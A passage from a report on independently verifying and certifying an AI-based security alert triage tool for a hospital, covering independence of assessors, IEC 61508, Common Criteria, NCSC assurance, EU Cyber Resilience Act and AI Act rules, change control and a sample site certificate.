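No public incident report appears to describe an attack that succeeded because an AI triage tool wrongly closed the decisive alert. The closest examples are the two security events that AACT missed at Sophos. Turcotte and colleagues say that people reported both events afterwards and Sophos corrected them, but don't describe the attacks or any harm.

This absence is weak evidence that such closures are harmless. Wrong closures are hard to discover, and an organisation that finds one has little reason to publicise it. An investigator may also conclude that the company "missed" a warning without asking whether a person or a program dismissed it. Practitioners evidently expect the problem. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his field had gone "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

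To help the hospital recognise a case of its own, engineers should list every alert that the attack raised after each confirmed intrusion, along with the tool's verdict, the evidence the reviewer opened, and when anyone responded. This gives a set of attack alerts whose labels don't depend on the original triage decision. The set will be small and will include only intrusions that somebody discovered, so the hospital still needs the blind sample to look for others.

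## Independent verification and certification

The vendor supplies some of the evidence described so far, and the hospital collects the rest. Neither is neutral, because the vendor wants to sell the tool and the hospital managers who chose it would rather not learn that it misses attacks. An outside assessor can repeat the important tests before anyone certifies the tool.

Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. NASA, the US space agency, describes the aim as finding out whether developers built the right system and built it correctly. Suppose the specification requires the triage tool to withhold a verdict when a log search fails. An engineer can verify this by making a search fail. A tool that passes verification would still fail validation if it withheld verdicts so often that reviewers fell behind and missed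 attacks.

Certification is a formal declaration by a recognised body that a product or arrangement meets stated requirements. Its value depends on those requirements, and a genuine certificate can have nothing to do with missed attacks.

### Independence in method, management and money

NASA judges a checking team's independence on technical, managerial and financial grounds. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) refers readers to the definitions in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation.

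Technical independence means the checkers did not help build the system and form their own understanding of it, using their own tools where possible. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to test and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means somebody outside the development project controls the checkers' budget, so the developer can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

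A 1993 National Academies Press report on Space Shuttle software calls independence the most misunderstood feature of independent verification. It also warns that managers facing deadlines and tight budgets can end up reducing checks when they should increase them.

An assessor can easily lose technical independence by labelling the test alerts with the same language model that the triage tool runs on. If that model mistakes an intruder's mail-forwarding rule for a harmless one, the label and the tool's verdict will both be wrong, and the test will count the verdict as correct because they match. The assessor can avoid this by taking the labels from the record of how testers staged each attack.

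Managerial independence requires the assessor to choose the attacks and the test days. If the head of the security operations centre could postpone a test because of a staff shortage, the results would leave out the days when reviewers are most likely to miss something.

Financial independence is the hardest of the three kinds to achieve, because vendors often pay for the certification of their own products. Charging the fee whether or not the product passes would help, as would a public record of every attempt. If a vendor submits ten versions of a tool, all too unreliable to certify, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

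Outside checking can find problems that excellent developers miss. On major projects such as the Shuttle and the International Space Station, NASA found problems well into operations despite the work of its best engineers, and it credits new tools and perspectives with revealing them.

### More independence where more is at stake

NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent verification only for projects in the agency's top category, some in the second category, and any others that senior managers select.

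IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a finer scale. It defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's rule on who may assess a system at each level, which comes to this:

| Safety integrity level | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
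| 2 | An independent person or department, depending on the circumstances |
| 3 | An independent department or organisation, depending on the circumstances |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

Novel or complex designs call for the more independent choice at levels 2 and 3. Language-model agents are surely both.

The hospital can't work out its level from its miss rate, because that rate is too high for even level 1. If the hospital gets 600 alerts a day and one in a thousand is an attack, a joint miss rate of 2% means one missed attack alert about every 83 days. For a system in such frequent use, level 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in eleven years. The comparison is rough because many missed alerts do no harm, but the misses are about 50 times as frequent as the failures level 1 allows.

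The possible consequences are a better guide to how independent the assessor should be. ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, explains that IEC 61508 also ties independence to consequences, while IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does not and is less strict. On that basis, a tool that closes alerts from intensive care without human review needs assessment by an independent organisation. An assessor from another department might be enough for a tool that only orders a queue that reviewers always finish.

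According to Omron, a company may be able to use one of its own divisions as the "independent organisation" under IEC 61508, if the division is skilled and its management and resources are separate from the developers'. The hospital should probably still not accept the vendor's own division as the assessor, since the vendor would lose the sale if the tool failed the assessment.

### What the assessor would rerun

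The assessor should start from the raw results, with one verdict per alert, and recalculate the vendor's miss rate. Summaries leave too much room for doubt, as Sophos's 1.36% did. The new tests would include:

- fresh attacks staged on a copy of the hospital's network, with several runs of each alert, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input
- failed log searches, with the assessor choosing which sources to switch off
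- attempts to disconnect clinical equipment through the tool's account and through any script that acts on its verdicts.

The vendor must not have seen the test attacks or the answers. This rules out public recordings, which the underlying model may have learned. It also rules out the hospital's past incidents if the vendor used them to set up the tool.

Keeping the test set secret is difficult when the tool runs on the vendor's servers, because each test sends the vendor the alerts. A tool that learns from recent decisions could also learn from the test unintentionally. The contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the data, and the assessor can hold back part of the set for the next version. If the tool fails, the assessor can tell the vendor which kinds of attack it missed and show a few examples, but the retest needs new cases.

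None of this measures how well reviewers correct the tool's misses. Suppose two hospitals buy the same certified tool, which misses 10% of attack alerts. At the first, reviewers have five minutes per alert and can open the mailbox logs, and they correct 80% of the tool's misses. At the second, they have two minutes and cannot open the logs, and they correct 30%. The tool's errors add 2 percentage points to the joint miss rate at the first hospital and 7 at the second.

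G3, the claim about reviewers, and G4, the claim about the tool and reviewers together, therefore need an assessment at the customer's site. The assessment relies mainly on planted alerts, and the assessor, not the reviewers' manager, should choose the cases and keep the register. The assessor should also attend a night shift and ask reviewers in private what happens when they overrule the tool.

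### What existing certificates cover

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating product security. The vendor lists a product's security functions, and a licensed laboratory checks that a specific version performs them and tries to break it. The laboratory's search for weaknesses is graded in levels called AVA_VAN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these levels as a widely used way to express resistance to attack, and uses level 4 as the minimum when describing the secure chips in payment cards. A triage tool with a high level would be hard for an intruder to take over, but it could still label the intruder's alerts benign.

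Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has developed principles-based assurance, which is closer to a safety case. NCSC's *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* describes assessing technology against structured principles and claims, using the claims, argument and evidence method. NCSC's *Assuring technology* explains that outside laboratories carry out the assessments. The first products had completed assessment by early 2026.

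NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) groups its principles under five themes. GRC Solutions, a company that offers the testing, lists them as design and development, the build environment, deployment and maintenance, communication with customers, and product-specific matters. A claim about missed attacks would fit naturally under the last theme, if the NCSC wrote one for triage tools.

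The third route is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. A compliant product carries the CE mark. The requirements include having no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. The requirement to minimise harm to the services of other devices and networks is relevant to the hazard of a stopped service, but no requirement sets a detection rate.

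| Route | What a pass means | How close it comes to missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version performs its listed security functions and withstood attacks of a stated strength | The vendor may list detection as a function, usually without a rate |
| NCSC's principles-based assurance | An outside laboratory examined the evidence for claims about how the vendor designs, builds and maintains the product | The product-specific theme has room for such a claim |
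| Cyber Resilience Act | The product meets the EU's security requirements, according to its maker and, for some products, an outside body | The maker must warn users of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant cybersecurity risks |

That duty to warn may be more useful to the hospital than the CE mark. If a vendor knows that its tool dismisses attacks when searches return nothing, it arguably has to disclose this.

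### Which products need an outside assessment in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act lets most manufacturers assess their own products, but has stricter rules for "important" ones, in two classes. SIEM systems are in class I. Their makers may assess themselves only if they fully apply recognised European standards or an accepted equivalent. If they don't, or if no such standards exist, they need an outside body. Intrusion detection and prevention systems are in class II, where an outside assessment is always necessary. (The makers of open-source products in either class may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation.)

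A product's class depends on its core function. The European Commission gives the example of software that automates responses to security events. This software can often gather and analyse data as a SIEM does, but it generally doesn't count as a SIEM because that isn't its core function.

| How the vendor supplies triage | Likely class | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| As a feature of a SIEM | I | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
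| As a feature of an intrusion detection system | II | An outside body |
| As separate software that receives alerts and returns verdicts | Probably neither | The maker |
| As a pure cloud service, with nothing installed at the hospital | Probably outside the Act | Nobody, under this Act |

The third row is uncertain because an agent that searches many log sources and presents its findings nearly fits the legal description of a SIEM, and an authority might treat it as one. If the table is right, the law requires an outside assessment of the detector that raises an alert but often does not require one for the tool that dismisses it.

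The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on sale by then are exempt until their makers substantially modify them. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products too.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. It excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", so an ordinary triage tool at a power company is probably not high-risk.

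Some doubt remains because a recital guides how a law is read but doesn't itself create duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says a safety component can be one whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A missed intrusion at a power company could do that. However, the Commission had kept the distinction in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, those guidelines leave purely cybersecurity tools outside the critical-infrastructure category.

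The other way is through regulated products. The European Commission says the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment. A triage function inside a medical device might qualify, but a tool that watches the whole hospital network is hardly a component of any device. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on an earlier document that would have included AI security components in internet-connected devices. The Digital Omnibus has since excluded products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks other than health and safety risks.

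High-risk systems are subject to Article 14, on human oversight. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this awareness is hard to enforce, and that a duty on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Analysts in the phishing trial missed mislabelled attacks even though they knew the agent's error rates, which supports the criticism.

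Article 14 is not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

For a hospital in the EU with an ordinary triage tool, the position is roughly this:

| Rule | Whom it binds | From |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | Vendor and hospital | February 2025, in softer form since July 2026 |
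| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Vendor of a covered product | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security requirements | Vendor of a covered product | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably nobody, so it is only a model | – |
| Common Criteria, NCSC principles, IEEE 1012, IEC 61508 | Nobody, unless a contract or another regulator requires them | – |

The training duty is weak because it requires measures to support staff's understanding of AI, but no particular level of understanding in any individual. A hospital could comply even if its reviewers caught none of the tool's errors. No rule in the table requires anyone to measure a joint miss rate. The hospital can require this measurement in its purchase contract, since the Cyber Resilience Act expressly leaves buyers free to ask for more.

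### Changes that should reopen the case

A certificate describes an arrangement that starts to change almost at once. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product may need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A patch for a known vulnerability usually doesn't count. A new language model that dismissed twice as many attacks might not count either, because the tool's purpose and its own defences could be unchanged. Common Criteria has rules on "assurance continuity" for changed products, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) revised them for the EU's version of the scheme. These rules also cover only the product.

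The hospital's safety case therefore needs its own list:

| Change | What it may invalidate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model or edits its instructions | Every claim about the tool and the reviewers | Replay recorded attacks, and retest reviewers if the tool's errors have changed |
| Engineers add a detection rule | The tool's miss rate on the new alerts, and the workload limit | Hide the tool's verdict on those alerts until tests cover them |
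| A log source disappears | The evidence available to tool and reviewers | Suspend recommendations that depend on it |
| Several reviewers leave | The catch rate | Test the newcomers and recalculate |
| The hospital turns on automatic closure | The whole case | Apply for a new certificate |

Staff turnover is easy to overlook because no software changes. Suppose the hospital's 14 reviewers catch 85% of the tool's wrong "benign" verdicts. If four of them leave and their replacements catch 50%, the team's rate falls to 75%, below the 80% in G3.

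A better model can also let more attacks through overall, even if reviewers stay as careful as before. If the old version missed 10% of attacks and reviewers caught 80% of those, 2% got past both. If the new version misses only 5%, but these are the hardest attacks to detect and reviewers catch half of them, 2.5% get past both. An assessor who looked only at the tool's score would approve the update.

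At two planted alerts a day, a useful estimate of the catch rate takes about four months. If the vendor changes the model every month, each version will be replaced before the hospital has that estimate. The hospital could negotiate the right to keep one version for six months, and run each new version in the background with its verdicts hidden from reviewers. The hospital's engineers would then know how the new version's errors differ from the current one's before any reviewer sees them.

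### Continuous evidence or a fixed approval

One way to handle constant change is to update the safety case continuously, reassessing its claims as new test results, version records and workload figures arrive. This suits security work better than an annual inspection, which could miss a harmful update for eleven months. It also fits the view that a safety case should be maintained until the system is retired.

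An assurance case that updates itself can drift without anyone deciding to change it, especially if the people it assesses can adjust the limits. Frequent checks also produce false signals. With 14 planted alerts a week, a team that catches 85% of them on average will score below 80% in about one week in three. If every such week suspended the certificate, managers would soon learn to ignore the suspensions.

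The best approach seems to be combining fixed limits that only the outside assessor can change with evidence that the hospital updates continuously. The assessor could judge the catch rate on a rolling four-month total and set a separate alarm for a collapse in that rate. A team with a true rate of 85% would catch seven or fewer of a week's 14 planted alerts only about once in nine years, so that result would justify an immediate suspension. Expiry dates are still useful because somebody must then look for problems that no automatic measure covers.

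### A certificate for one site

Suppose the assessor freezes the tool's version for twelve weeks and plants about six attack alerts a day, 500 in all. Each comes from a separately staged attack, with 50 attacks of each of ten kinds, and carries whatever verdict the tool really gave. A defensible certificate might then contain the following entries, all invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Site | The hospital group's security operations centre, with the attached list of log sources |
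| Tool | The exact product version, model version and settings |
| Review arrangement | A reviewer opens every alert and sees the tool's verdict, with no automatic closure |
| Workload | At most 600 alerts a day and at least three reviewers on duty |
| Joint miss rate | 3.2% (16 of 500), with a 95% upper bound just under 5% |
| Weakest result | Misuse of administrators' accounts: 6 of 50 missed, with an upper bound of about 22% |
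| Exclusions | Attacks that raise no alert, kinds of attack outside the ten tested, and days above the workload limit |
| Main open doubt | Planted attacks were about ten times as common as real ones, so reviewers may miss more in ordinary use |
| Assessor | Name, source of payment and number of earlier attempts |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or sooner after any change on the attached list |

This arrangement fails G1, which allows a joint miss rate of only 2%. The assessor can certify "below 5%" for this mix of attacks, and the hospital's risk owner then has to accept the higher figure or change the arrangement, for example by requiring a second reviewer for alerts about administrators' accounts. An assessor who made that decision for the hospital would be judging their own choice at the next renewal.

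### Cost, false comfort and slower defence

The most obvious objection is that few hospitals can afford this. At an hour per case, 500 staged attacks take 500 hours to prepare, and the assessor's fee is extra. Customers could share part of the cost, since tests of the tool alone don't have to be repeated in full at every site. The NCSC already lets developers reuse earlier evidence on four of its five themes. Reviewer tests are harder to share, though a group of hospitals could share a library of attacks and adapt it to each network. A small hospital might still be better off avoiding automatic closure and accepting a less precise result.

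Certificates can also falsely reassure buyers. BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)* lists greater confidence in choosing security products among the scheme's aims, but a buyer may easily take a mark certifying that software is secure as proof that it finds attacks. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023), a report on the British scheme, recommends that the NCSC maintain a specialist team for communicating assurance. Putting the miss rate, the weakest result and the exclusions on the certificate's first page would help, though not with buyers who look only for the logo. A certificate with no miss rate may be worse than no certificate if it stops the buyer from asking questions.

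The most serious worry is that certification could slow defence, because the hospital needs a detection rule the same day a new attack appears. The certificate can prevent this delay by allowing urgent changes under a fallback agreed in advance. The new rule goes live, and reviewers judge its alerts without the tool's verdict until engineers have tested the tool on them. The fallback has to cover only a small part of the queue, because three reviewers on duty, at eight minutes an alert, couldn't judge all of it this way.

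Urgent changes to the tool itself deserve more suspicion, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Replaying a few hundred recorded attacks through a new version takes an afternoon, a reasonable delay for most updates. If intruders are already exploiting a vulnerability in the old version, the hospital should install the patch at once and withhold the tool's recommendations until the replay is finished.
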